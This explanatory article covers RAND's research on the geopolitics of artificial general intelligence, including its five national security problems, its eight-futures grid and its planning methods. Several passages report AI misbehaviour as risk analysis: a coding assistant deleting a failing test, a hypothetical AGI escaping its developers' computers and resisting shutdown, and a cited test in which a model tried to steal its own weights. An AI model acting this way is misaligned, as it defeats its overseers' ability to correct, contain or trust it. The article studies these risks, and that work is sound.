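# RAND's Scenarios and Exercises on the Emergence of Artificial General Intelligence

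## RAND's AGI programme and the terms it uses

The RAND Corporation is an American nonprofit that researches public policy for governments and other clients. Since 2023 it has published more and more work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. RAND studies what the US government should do if AGI appears, through scenarios, crisis exercises, mathematical models of a race between the United States and China, and strategy papers.

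The US Army Air Forces created Project RAND in 1946, under a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company, to retain civilian scientists who had worked on the war. According to RAND's *Our History*, the first assignment was to design a "world-circling spaceship", with a three-week deadline. The project split from Douglas in 1948 and became an independent nonprofit. RAND says its name is a contraction of "research and development". It now has about 2,000 staff and operates four federally funded centers that do research for the US government. RAND says it also works for US state and local governments, allied governments, international organizations, universities, foundations and companies, among others.

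RAND's reputation rests largely on its Cold War work. The RAND strategist Herman Kahn studied the likely consequences of nuclear war and how a country might survive one, and his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War* treated a nuclear exchange as something a state could win. RAND researchers also developed the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. RAND's December 2025 newsletter *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* applied that puzzle to the competition over AGI.

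### From one paper to a research center

RAND's AGI work began in November 2023 with *AI and Geopolitics*, a short paper by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023). It sketched four near-term futures that differed in who controlled AI, and mentioned AGI only as a possible later development. The next month RAND launched its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd describe it as a group of technologists, diplomats, economists, philosophers and regional specialists working on a single question, how the US government should respond if AGI emerges. In June 2025 their essay opened the initiative's Substack newsletter, which they called an experiment in publishing ideas faster than RAND's long reports allow.

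The initiative was at first part of RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, where it also commissioned outside work. This included RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers produced jointly with Perry World House, a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania. RAND still called the work an "initiative" in February 2026, when it published a webinar by Mitre and Predd (2026), *The Geopolitics of AGI*. It has since created a separate center for the work, the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page, "hundreds" of simulations have been run so far. RAND's *Research and Commentary* page for the center lists 75 publications and commentaries.

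Much of the early output dealt with rivalry between states, but the subject has since widened. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma et al., 2026), published on 16 November 2026, draws on 26 games about economic and social disruption, which RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. Two recent Substack essays show some of the center's other interests. One argues that AGI will not allow the time to adapt that nuclear strategists had. The other uses a dataset of AI developers to examine how well the US would cope if the next breakthrough came from something other than ever-larger language models.

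RAND says it initiated the center's research and funds it from operating income and philanthropic gifts. The November 2026 report also lists distributions from RAND's long-term investment fund as a source. RAND says its donors and grantors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations". This is RAND's own assurance, but readers can check its published list of funders for relevant interests.

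### What counts as AGI

RAND's papers define AGI differently. The two definitions that differ most are in RAND's July 2025 newsletter *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, which describes AGI as AI able to perform "any intellectual task humans can perform", and Mitre and Predd's launch essay, which refers to human-level or superhuman cognition "across a wide variety of tasks". *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as AGI if it matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work.

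The same model can count as AGI under one of these definitions but not another. Suppose a model can do nearly all the work of an accountant, a programmer and a paralegal, but is poor at judging which research questions are worth a decade of work. It does not qualify under the "any intellectual task" wording, because one real gap is enough to rule it out. It probably qualifies under the European report's wording, since the gap covers a small part of the economy. It clearly qualifies under Mitre and Predd's wording, as arguably do some existing models. Forecasts also depend on the definition. Negele and colleagues think AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier, but that estimate is based on their own definition and does not apply to a stricter one.

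Mitre and Predd call the threshold for AGI "unknown, potentially unknowable", but argue that governments face much the same planning problem on either side of it, because increasingly capable AI will be changing economies and armed forces anyway. They also argue that if the US assumes AGI is impossible and it then arrives, the government will have done no thinking about it, whereas if the US prepares and AGI never comes, it will only have spent some money on studies.

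That seems a sound argument for doing research. It is weaker for expensive or risky policies, where the downside of acting too early is no longer small and the lack of a threshold becomes a practical problem. For example, RAND's own *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticizes a proposal that the United States and China deter each other by threatening to attack each other's AI projects, partly because nobody can identify an obvious point at which to launch such an attack.

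### How far AI has come

The most widely cited measure of progress comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues proposed the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then gave the same tasks to AI models to find the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon can do about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work in human time, not how long the model runs.

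The best models then had a time horizon of about an hour. METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements with tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. Some abilities were still improving exponentially and becoming harder to measure.

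Models do less well where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that models are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for each success. This is straightforward when a computer can check the answer, but much harder when the task is to choose a research direction whose value may take years to show.

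The growth rate of METR's time horizons looks solid, but the lengths of the horizons are less certain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human timings, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the timings as large as the normal spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

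The writer Ramez Naam (2026) makes a broader criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares time horizons at 80% reliability with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how AI performs in their own daily work. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This comparison also calls for caution, because Naam derives the METR-style numbers from a separate index of benchmark scores, and a company's real workload may include tasks that nobody could complete. But these problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap, which, like METR's own results on judgment, suggests that real work is messier than a test with an answer key.

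Current models therefore fall short of RAND's definition based on "any intellectual task" but may already meet the one based on "a wide variety of tasks". The November 2026 report calls AGI "hypothetical", which is fair under the first definition and doubtful under the second. The pace of progress also affects how to read the rest of the programme. When RAND ran the first of the 26 games in that report, the best models had a horizon of roughly an hour or two. RAND published the findings about 19 months later. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows more than twentyfold in that time.

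### Superintelligence, misalignment and loss of control

Superintelligence is a step beyond AGI. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, defines it as a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence across all fields. Segal writes that it could arrive in three to five years if larger models trained on more data keep improving at the predicted rate, but notes that other researchers doubt this. RAND does not always distinguish the two. Mitre and Predd's "human-level or superhuman-level" covers both, so "AGI" in these papers can mean a machine about as able as a good analyst or one that no analyst could follow. The difference greatly affects whether people could supervise it.

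Misalignment means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people who design or operate it. The idea was part of the programme from the beginning, though expressed in plainer words. Pavel and colleagues warned in 2023 that AI could have "motives and objectives that differ considerably" from those of governments and companies, and might therefore become an independent actor in world politics.

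Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down. It often appears alongside misalignment, but either can happen without the other. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test when told to fix the program is slightly misaligned, but its user can switch it off. Someone might also deliberately release a program that copies itself from computer to computer. The program does exactly what its author wanted, but the author can no longer stop it. People worry most about the two problems combined, in a capable system that has its own aims and that nobody can stop. A rogue AI agent is such a system acting in the world outside anyone's control.

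### Scenarios and forecasts

Most of RAND's AGI work consists of scenarios. A scenario here is a description of a possible future, detailed enough to test a plan against. Unlike a forecast, which estimates what will happen or how likely it is, a scenario has no probability attached.

The best-known AI scenario of recent years, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is closer to a forecast. It tells a dated story of the coming years with two alternative endings. Kokotajlo and colleagues presented it as their best guess and wrote that "our goal is predictive accuracy". They later clarified that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Events can prove such a text wrong, and its writers invited people to challenge it as a prediction.

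Nobody can score RAND's futures in the same way. RAND never said that any of its eight AGI futures would happen, so the report has not failed if seven of them don't. The proper test is whether the futures are plausible and whether they expose weaknesses in a plan that its makers would otherwise have missed. But without odds, the scenarios don't directly show a minister with a limited budget which future to prepare for first. The programme does include some prediction, since Negele and colleagues' range of 2030 to 2040 is a loose forecast.

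### The kinds of output

RAND's publications on AGI fall into five groups, and they offer different kinds of evidence.

- The problem list names five national security problems that AGI could create. It is a way of sorting the debate, and much of the later work refers back to it.
- The futures grid comes from RAND's report of July 2025. It sets out eight long-run outcomes according to how few actors develop and own AGI, and whether the result favors the United States.
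- The exercises put people in a room with an imagined crisis. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in their own *Infinite Potential* report, describe participants working through the crisis with a simulated National Security Advisor. The reports record what those participants thought, which is useful to know but is not a measurement of what a government would do.
- The game models are mathematical. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, gives the players in an AGI race a set of moves and payoffs, works out what each would rationally do, and then adds shared dangers such as misalignment to see whether cooperation becomes worthwhile. The answers are only as good as the payoffs.
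- The strategy papers argue for a course of action. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, for instance, want the United States to put avoiding disaster on the way to AGI ahead of winning the race or slowing it down.

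## The five national security problems

RAND's list of five problems comes from a paper that Mitre and Predd published in February 2025. The problems are wonder weapons, systemic shifts in power, nonexperts able to build weapons of mass destruction, artificial entities with agency, and instability on the way to AGI. Mitre, a former Pentagon strategist who heads RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division, presented the list to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee on 25 March 2025.

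Mitre's testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), opened by asking what the US government would do if it learned from a leading AI lab's announcement that the lab's next model could produce the equivalent of a million programmers, all as capable as the top 1% of human ones. Mitre thought such a model could upset the balance between attack and defense in cyberspace.

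### Wonder weapons

A wonder weapon is a sudden AI-enabled capability that gives its first owner a decisive military advantage. Mitre's example is a system so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyber defenses that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike", which leaves the enemy unable to retaliate in cyberspace. The phrase adapts a Cold War term for a nuclear attack that destroys the other side's weapons before it can fire them.

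The argument is that the first country to reach AGI would soon use it to gain a capability that nobody else has. Because its rivals couldn't retaliate, it could attack them, or threaten to, at little risk. Mitre expects this to disrupt the military balance in important regions, create proliferation risks and speed up the race.

The first-mover advantage is the gain from reaching a capability before anyone else. Its size and duration both matter. A cyber weapon that works for six months is worth a lot to a country willing to use it in that time, but much less to one that wants a permanent threat. A rival may also have its own AI looking for the same security holes and closing them.

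Nobody knows what form a wonder weapon would take. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* gives typical proposals, including an AGI that reveals where an adversary keeps its nuclear weapons and one that outthinks human commanders or politicians. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds defenses strong enough to undermine mutually assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return. NSI (2025), a summary of a talk Mitre gave under the same title as the testimony, mentions tools that accurately predict the outcomes of complex situations and notes that no wonder weapon existed in June 2025. Models have since become much better at hacking, but they are still some way from enabling an attack that no major power could answer.

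These proposals differ greatly in how much power they would give. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which lets a country subdue opponents without disturbing nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which ends deterrence. Mitre's example seems to be subnuclear dominance, because the strike, taken literally, stops the victim from retaliating in cyberspace but would leave a nuclear-armed victim with its missiles.

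The problem also depends on the weapon working almost perfectly and on its owner being confident of this beforehand. If a country has 100 independent ways of hitting back and an attack has a 99% chance of disabling each one, the chance of disabling all 100 is only about 37%. Real systems often share software, so one flaw could disable many at once and improve the attacker's odds. But the attacker can't rehearse against the real target without risking discovery, and few leaders would start a war based on an estimate they couldn't check.

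In *Import AI 473*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, Clark (2026) describes a RAND strategy paper that lists five main uncertainties about the path to superintelligence. One is whether any single actor can build a decisive lead.

### Systemic shifts in power

AGI could also change the balance of power without any single decisive weapon. Several countries could get access to AGI and adopt it on a large scale in their armed forces, which would begin to change what makes an army strong. Mitre mentions the contest between hiders and finders. If AI can pick out a submarine or a mobile missile launcher from a mass of sensor data, countries that rely on concealment lose much of their protection. The balance could also shift between precision and mass, for instance from a few accurate missiles towards thousands of cheap drones, and between centralized and decentralized command.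 Countries better placed to exploit and manage such changes could gain a great deal of influence.

For this problem, Mitre cites *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a 2010 book by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, for the view that being able to adopt a new technology has mattered more than making the breakthrough first. For example, Britain's navy pioneered the aircraft carrier, but by the Second World War the American and Japanese navies were making much better use of it.

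A country therefore benefits from wonder weapons by inventing them first and from systemic shifts by adopting new technology well. A government that fears wonder weapons would fund the leading lab and guard the lab's secrets. A government that accepts Horowitz's lesson would spend more on training, usable data, secure networks and faster purchasing, and would want to get good models to ordinary units quickly, which heavy secrecy would hinder.

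According to expert panelists cited by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), US firms often emphasize frontier breakthroughs, while China's "AI Plus" strategy puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries. The panelists cautioned against treating the competition as a simple race to AGI. A July 2026 RAND paper divides the competition into five races: to develop AGI, to turn AI into military power, to adopt it across the economy, to dominate the global AI ecosystem, and to manage large-scale risk. A country could win the first and still lose ground overall. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who has written for RAND, urges the government to absorb today's AI quickly and not wait for an uncertain future.

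Horowitz's pattern would probably hold for AGI, at least in the early years. Navies were slow to adopt the carrier because people had to learn to fly from it, build the supply chain and persuade skeptical admirals. An AGI could do some of this work itself, by writing the software, planning the training and redesigning the logistics, so the first to invent it might also be the first to adopt it. But legislatures would still have to approve budgets, generals would have to trust the AGI, and factories would take time to build.

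### Empowered nonexperts

Many people who would like to cause mass harm don't know how. Mitre worries that AGI could act as a "malicious mentor" by explaining the specific steps towards a dangerous weapon, such as virulent malware, and putting them in context for someone without the training. More people could then pose a serious threat.

The argument depends on the assumption that lack of knowledge is what holds these people back. That is more plausible for malware than for pathogens. Malware is code, so a model that can write it has completed most of the task. Someone who wants to make a pathogen also needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, and can fail at any stage. Mitre acknowledges that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, but thinks other technologies are also lowering the practical barriers. AI agents, for instance, may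 be able to carry out some of the tasks directly.

The category's name covers only nonexperts, but AI could also make experts more dangerous. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes one who worries both that AI could let nonexperts make existing weapons and that it could help experts make new ones. A trained biologist with bad intentions could be more dangerous than an empowered nonexpert, since the biologist's remaining barriers are lower.

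### Artificial entities

AGI might also become an actor in its own right. Mitre describes an AGI with advanced programming skills that "break[s] out of the box", escaping its developers' computers and acting across the internet. It could then make consequential decisions without human control. It might be misaligned and do harm that nobody intended. In the extreme case, people lose control of it because pursuing its objectives gives it a reason to resist being turned off. Mitre cites July 2023 Senate testimony by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio for this last step.

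A system with almost any objective will usually achieve less of it if someone switches the system off. A capable system that pursues its objective hard enough may therefore try to prevent shutdown, even if it doesn't fear death or want power.

The chain also requires the system to keep to its objectives over long periods, find computers to run on and a way to pay for or steal them, and stay ahead of the people trying to remove it. There is some evidence for the early steps. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which cites Mitre and Predd's paper, quotes research by Anthropic in which its model Claude sometimes attempted to steal its own weights when given an easy opportunity. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so a copy of them is a copy of the model. But the researchers had built an artificial setting for the test, and attempting an easy escape does not show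 that a model could survive afterwards.

### Instability

Countries could fight over AGI before anyone has it. Mitre argues that what governments believe about the technology could matter as much as the technology itself. If one government thinks AGI is close and will give its owner a decisive lead, it may build up its forces or attack first to avoid falling behind. Its rival sees the preparations and reasons the same way. Mitre compares this to the nuclear arms race and the miscalculations people feared during the Cold War.

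This is the only problem on the list that doesn't require AGI to be possible. It assumes that leaders believe in a large first-mover advantage, would take serious risks over it, and can't see clearly what the other side is doing. A government that could inspect its rival's labs would have less reason to act on its worst guess.

The danger probably varies across the four phases that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) describes: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it. Mitre's reasoning suggests that the cusp is especially dangerous, because the country that is behind may think it has one last chance to act. CNAS also warns that the phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. This could remove the moment of greatest temptation, but it could also lead a government to believe that a country is on the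 cusp when it isn't.

### Why a measure against one problem can worsen another

According to NSI, Mitre stressed that progress on one of the five problems may undermine progress on others. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives two examples. A test that measures how well a model can help with cyberattacks could also help someone train a model to be better at such attacks. Research on how models work internally, which scientists pursue mainly to make AI safer, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. These designs are no safer, and they help developers with fewer resources, including those in China that face export controls.

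A broader policy can affect all five problems at once. Suppose, to take an example that isn't from RAND, that the US government tries to bring AGI forward by a year. It rushes permits for power plants and data centers, gives a leading lab access to government data, and waives safety tests that would delay the next release.

The policy makes it less likely that China gets a wonder weapon first, which is its purpose. It also means such a weapon could exist sooner, and a spy who steals the model may get the weapon too. On systemic shifts, the policy could help or hurt the United States. US forces would get better models sooner but would have a year less to learn how to use them, and some of the money and talent would have gone to the lab.

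The risk from nonexperts gets worse because biologists and software companies have less time to prepare defenses. The risk from artificial entities probably gets worse too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that dropping safety rules to race would greatly increase the security threats from AGI. Supporters of acceleration reply that a country with a comfortable lead can slow down for safety later. That is possible, but a government that had just removed safety tests would have to restore them when it seemed closest to winning the race.

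U.S. haste could cause instability. Chinese leaders would see it and might conclude that Washington expects a decisive advantage. They could speed up their own work or try to sabotage the U.S. lab. Tensions might ease if the U.S. lead grew so large that China stopped trying to catch up, but the United States would have to get through the dangerous period first.

Restricting access to model weights helps keep nonexperts from developing weapons of mass destruction, because anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards. It also makes a wonder weapon harder to steal. But it can slow adoption by allies and smaller companies, and a rival that can see less of the work may become more suspicious.

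RAND's advice has the same difficulty. In the video that accompanies the testimony, Mitre recommends that the government ensure its security officials understand the technology, which private companies are developing. The government should also experiment with military uses, including "potential pathways to a wonder weapon", and plan for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese lead. Although looking for a wonder weapon is sensible if a rival might find one, a rival that learns of the search has a new reason to believe that such weapons are possible and that the United States wants one. Mitre says instability starts this way.

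Mitre suggested that the senators use the five problems as a rubric for the new National Defense Strategy, which the Pentagon was then starting to write. A reader would check how the strategy deals with each problem. For example, a strategy devoted to getting AI to the troops faster would do well on systemic shifts but might have nothing on artificial entities. The rubric is good at finding such gaps, but it is less useful for judging a strategy that addresses all five problems, because it has no standard for how much is enough. If Mitre is right about the trade-offs, a reader would also need to check how each measure affects the other four problems, which is much harder.

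### Where the United States and China could cooperate

A follow-up RAND paper examines conflict, competition and cooperation between the United States and China across the five problems. RAND's August 2025 newsletter, *Reducing AI Risks*, quotes its conclusions. The researchers think at least some cooperation would probably leave both countries better placed to avoid bad outcomes. They don't expect cooperation to happen by itself, and call for "a deliberate and carefully calibrated diplomatic effort" to begin immediately, partly so that the competition doesn't lead to an avoidable war.

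The case for cooperation between the United States and China is strongest where neither country gains from the other's misfortune. Empowered nonexperts are the clearest example. A pathogen released by a terrorist group would threaten both countries equally, and no government benefits when such groups have better tools. An AGI that escapes across the internet would also endanger both, but the incentive to cooperate is a little weaker because each government may trust its own labs and see the other's carelessness as the whole problem.

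Instability gives both sides a reason to talk even if they agree on nothing else, because an unwanted war would hurt both. They could set up direct lines between their leaders or warn each other before large tests without either country giving up its lead.

Wonder weapons offer much less room for cooperation, because an advantage for one country makes the other vulnerable, and a government that thinks it is close to one has strong reason to hide it. Systemic shifts also mainly involve competition, although both economies could grow by adopting AI. In Root's later game models for RAND, wonder weapons likewise worsen the rivalry, while shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment create possible grounds for cooperation.

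Before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Hass and Chan wrote for the Brookings Institution that US Treasury officials had signaled talks on AI cooperation over "security and threats from nonstate actors". This subject is close to RAND's category of empowered nonexperts, and the US and Chinese governments have the least to lose by agreeing on it.

Shared interests may still not be enough to get leaders to control AGI. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* contrasts nuclear weapons, whose mass effects last for generations, with information technologies, whose harms are intangible and whose uses are ambiguous. Leaders feel less urgency about controlling information technologies, especially if it means giving up a national advantage, and *The Path of Most Resistance* questions why AGI should be different. A serious attack or accident might change leaders' minds, but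 waiting for one is not an attractive policy.

### Overlaps, omissions and priorities

The five categories overlap a good deal. Instability largely results from belief in wonder weapons. Frelinger and Mueller, for instance, trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage. Wonder weapons and systemic shifts are also hard to distinguish in places. According to NSI's summary of Mitre's talk, a country could gain "a decisive strategic advantage as the first adopter", which makes a systemic shift sound much like a wonder weapon that takes effect more slowly.

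One capability can also appear under several headings. A model that is excellent at finding software flaws could serve as a wonder weapon for an army or a malicious mentor for a criminal, and could use the same skill to escape. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* groups such cases under dangerous capabilities, whether the harm comes from malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failure. RAND mostly sorts them by who is acting. This is convenient for a government, because the armed forces, the police and AI regulators can each see which part is theirs, but the survey's single category makes it easier to notice that one safeguard on one model might help with all of them. Anyone adding up the risks from RAND's list should be careful not to count the same capability several times.

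The most serious omission is the concentration of power at home. A president, a general or a company could use AGI to escape the checks that normally constrain them, because AGI could replace the officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) includes ways of concentrating power in its list of challenges, along with the lock-in of particular values, the treatment of digital minds and damage to people's ability to know what is true. One could stretch "systemic shifts" to cover some of this, but Mitre's version is about the balance of power between countries. The omission is understandable in a paper for the national security community, but it matters for policy because a crash program that gives a few people in government control of the best AI looks safer when judged by RAND's list than it would if the list included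 this danger.

Economic and social disruption is also largely missing from the five as a separate problem. RAND has since given it far more attention, notably in the 26 games that Sytsma analysed.

Mitre's testimony doesn't rank the problems. Any ranking would need estimates of likelihood, which RAND mostly avoids, and would depend on the criterion used. One expert in the survey put immediate and tangible effects on security and society first, while another gave priority to risks that are hard to prevent and possibly irreversible. Malware written by nonexperts would come near the top of RAND's list by the first criterion, and an AGI beyond human control probably would by the second, even if it seemed much less likely.

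Leaving the five problems unranked makes them less useful for decisions, as does leaving the scenarios without probabilities. If a measure eases one problem and worsens another, nobody can settle the trade-off without some idea of which is worse. A later paper by Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, names two conditions for humanity to benefit from AI: an ecosystem in which people live alongside AI and keep meaningful agency, and a global security architecture stable enough to let them build it. The paper calls these conditions interdependent and doesn't rank them either, but it does explain what the security measures are for.

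## How the eight AGI futures were built

RAND's eight futures go beyond the five problems to describe who might hold power once AGI exists or the world has given up on it. They build on four scenarios in Pavel and colleagues' 2023 paper about who controls AI. In one scenario, American companies keep the lead with little regulation. In another, the US government takes over AI development. In a third, three Chinese organizations announce an unexpected breakthrough. In the last, governments, companies and universities around the world develop AI through a shared consortium.

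The researchers asked technologists, policymakers and scholars to criticize these scenarios. The consensus was that China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance but might do better than the United States at putting existing AI into its weapons and industries. Pavel and colleagues also argued that AI lacks the chokepoints that help governments control nuclear weapons, because data and computing power are widely available. They therefore thought governments couldn't contain AI and should concentrate on limiting its harm, above all in biosecurity.

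The follow-up, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, July 2025), takes a different view of computing power. It treats export controls on advanced chips as an important way to influence how many actors can build AGI. Such controls would achieve little if computing power were as easy to get as the 2023 paper suggested.

### From drafts to interviews

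The researchers began the 2025 project by assuming that AGI is possible and will transform the world. They searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "geopolitics and AI". Academics had written little on the subject, so the researchers also collected statements from companies, journalists and technologists. They then drafted a set of outcomes, discussed them in 26 interviews, and revised them using the answers and further reading.

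The interviewees were AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. RAND looked for prominent commentators, especially those who had written about technology, AI and geopolitics together. The interviews were semistructured, meaning the interviewer had a list of questions but could depart from it, and each took about an hour. Interviewees said which outcome they thought most likely, which they preferred and what was missing. They also considered what would happen if the private sector led AI development and the government struggled to influence it, or if the government took over the computing resources.

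The outcomes discussed in the interviews were quite different from the final eight. The interview script lists five, although it gives the number as four. People govern AGI successfully in the "New Renaissance", an age of scientific discovery under human control, and in "The Corked Bottle", where fear of the risks stops development. Governance fails if AGI ends up dominant, if one country or alliance seizes it, or if nonstate groups use it to create a "neomedieval" world of weak states.

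These drafts were about whether humanity could govern AGI, while the final futures are about who gains power, from a US perspective. Some of the drafts clearly resemble final futures: the neomedieval world is similar to The Wild Frontier, and the victory of AGI is similar to The AGI Coup. The draft about a single dominant country became two futures, one for the United States and one for China. The Corked Bottle kept its name, even though in the final version both countries sign a treaty but continue developing AGI.

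The New Renaissance has no direct successor among the final futures. The closest is a future led by a coalition of democracies, which counts as favorable because it strengthens the United States. Cold War 2 and Mushroom Cloud Computing, which have no clear counterpart among the drafts, are both about rivalry between the United States and China. The revision therefore moved the project towards competition between states and dropped "AGI goes well for humanity" as a separate category.

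### What the interviewees thought

The interviewees generally agreed that the United States led in AI in 2025, and virtually all put China second. They expected AGI to bring serious risks even if it did what its developers intended, because people could misuse it and a few companies or governments could gain too much power. They also expected large economic disruption. Virtually all worried that society would not be resilient enough to cope. They thought existing regulation was poorly suited to AGI.

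They disagreed about what to do. Some wanted a "CERN for AI", modeled on the European physics laboratory, which would bring AGI development into one multilateral body. Others doubted this could work and wanted the United States to keep a permanent lead alongside trusted partners. Several proposed a partnership between governments and AI companies, but disagreed about whether it should include US rivals. They also had mixed views on which policies would extend the American lead, and were unsure how many actors would be able to build AGI.

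Pavel and colleagues report these views as themes, using words like "many" and "some". They asked which outcome was most likely but published no tally. Even a rough count would have been useful, though 26 commentators chosen for their prominence are not a representative sample of experts.

### The grid

The final design combines two levels of centralization, meaning how few actors develop and control AGI, with four geopolitical outcomes.

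| | AGI strengthens the United States | AGI strengthens US adversaries | AGI weakens both | AGI development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors race closely** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One actor leads** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues chose centralization because interviewees kept raising it and because governments can influence it. If AGI needs enormous computing power, few actors can afford to build it, but a technical breakthrough that cuts the cost would let many more do so. Export controls and limits on who may develop AI push towards centralization. Sharing research can centralize development when a formal coalition pools its work in one project, or spread it when the research is published openly.

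Interviewees disliked reducing the outcome to whether the United States "wins" or "loses", which is partly why there are four columns. The first three are based on how a country's power compares with what it had before AGI, so Cold War 2 is in the second column even though China only roughly catches up with the United States. The researchers considered a fifth outcome, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain at the expense of everyone else, but included it in the first two columns because one side usually gains more. A future can therefore count as an American success even if countries such as India or Brazil lose badly.

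### Assumptions and signposts

Each future consists of a short story followed by the assumptions behind it. This format draws on assumption-based planning, a method that RAND developed for the US Army as the Cold War was ending. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, argue that planning for a single most likely future is reasonable in stable times but risky when the world could change a great deal. They suggest that planners list the important assumptions behind a plan and work out which of them could fail. Planners then do the following:

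- They define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable.
- They take shaping actions to keep the assumption true, or to make it fail if they would prefer that.
- They take hedging actions to prepare for its failure.

In a 2002 book with the same title, Dewar applies the method to a dinner date on a restaurant patio. A forecast of rain is a signpost. Reserving a table is a shaping action, and asking to borrow a neighbor's car in case yours breaks down is a hedging action.

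One assumption behind several of the AGI futures is that AGI stays expensive to build. Suppose a government plans to control AGI through a treaty among the few countries that can afford it. The plan depends heavily on this assumption, because a treaty between governments is little use if a criminal group can train its own AGI. The assumption is also vulnerable, since better algorithms could cut the cost. A good signpost might be a small laboratory matching the best models for a hundredth of the price, with other laboratories then repeating the result. To keep the assumption true, the government could restrict chip sales and help AI companies guard their models. As a hedge, it could strengthen the defenses of power grids and hospitals against attackers who have AGI. (These are illustrations, as Pavel and colleagues don't set out signposts for their futures.)

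Real signposts are often harder to read. Dewar and colleagues found that technical signposts were fairly clear, because an enemy usually demonstrates a new weapon some time before fielding it. Political ones were more ambiguous. For example, one United Nations peacekeeping mission did not prove that the UN was replacing the United States as the world's policeman. Signposts about the cost of AI have some of the same ambiguity. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that developing useful AI may take much less capital than people thought. But useful AI isn't AGI, so DeepSeek is better treated as some evidence that the assumption that AGI requires a lot of capital is weakening than as proof that it has failed.

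Planners also need to compare the warning time with how long a response takes. If protecting the power grid takes five years and the signpost gives one year's warning, the government has to start before it sees the signpost. AI is advancing so fast that many of the most useful hedges probably have to start before their signposts appear.

Pavel and colleagues use only part of the method. Dewar and colleagues designed it to test an existing plan. They create each scenario by imagining that one of the plan's assumptions has failed, so each scenario bears on a decision someone has to make. Pavel and colleagues instead built the eight AGI futures from a grid, without an existing plan to test. They also didn't use the kind of computation described in Lempert (2019). *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* presents a RAND approach that tests strategies against a very large number of possible futures.

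The lists of assumptions are still useful, partly because the researchers are candid about what they don't know. For example, the coalition future assumes that leading in AI technology brings geopolitical advantage, but the researchers admit that this is unclear because a country that follows close behind might get most of the benefits. A later RAND report on "decisive economic advantage" examines when an early lead in AGI lasts.

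In RAND's crisis exercises, Predd, Chessen and Smith use "signpost" more loosely, for a crisis that marks a step towards a future transformed by AI.

### Why RAND chose extreme futures

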